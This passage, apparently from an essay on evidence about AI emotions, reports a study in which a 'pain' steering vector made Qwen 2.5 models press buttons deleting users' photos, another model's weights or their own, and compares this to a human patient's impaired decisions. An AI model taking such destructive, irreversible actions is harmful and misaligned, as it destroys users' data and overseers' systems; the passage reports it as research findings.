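Behaviour can also mislead. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a vector for pain from 25 open models and used it to steer the behaviour of Qwen 2.5 models. Depending on the test, the steered models pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% for unsteered models. They did so even when nothing suggested that it would bring relief, so the presses are weak evidence that they were seeking it. A steered model with 32 billion parameters, made to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, chose the harmful one 94% of the time.

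Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mostly disrupted the model's avoidance of harm. The model's accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 69%, so the steering didn't make it less knowledgeable. Elliot also kept his knowledge while making worse choices, but his choices got worse after damage to brain regions involved in emotion, whereas the model's got worse after researchers added something like an emotion.
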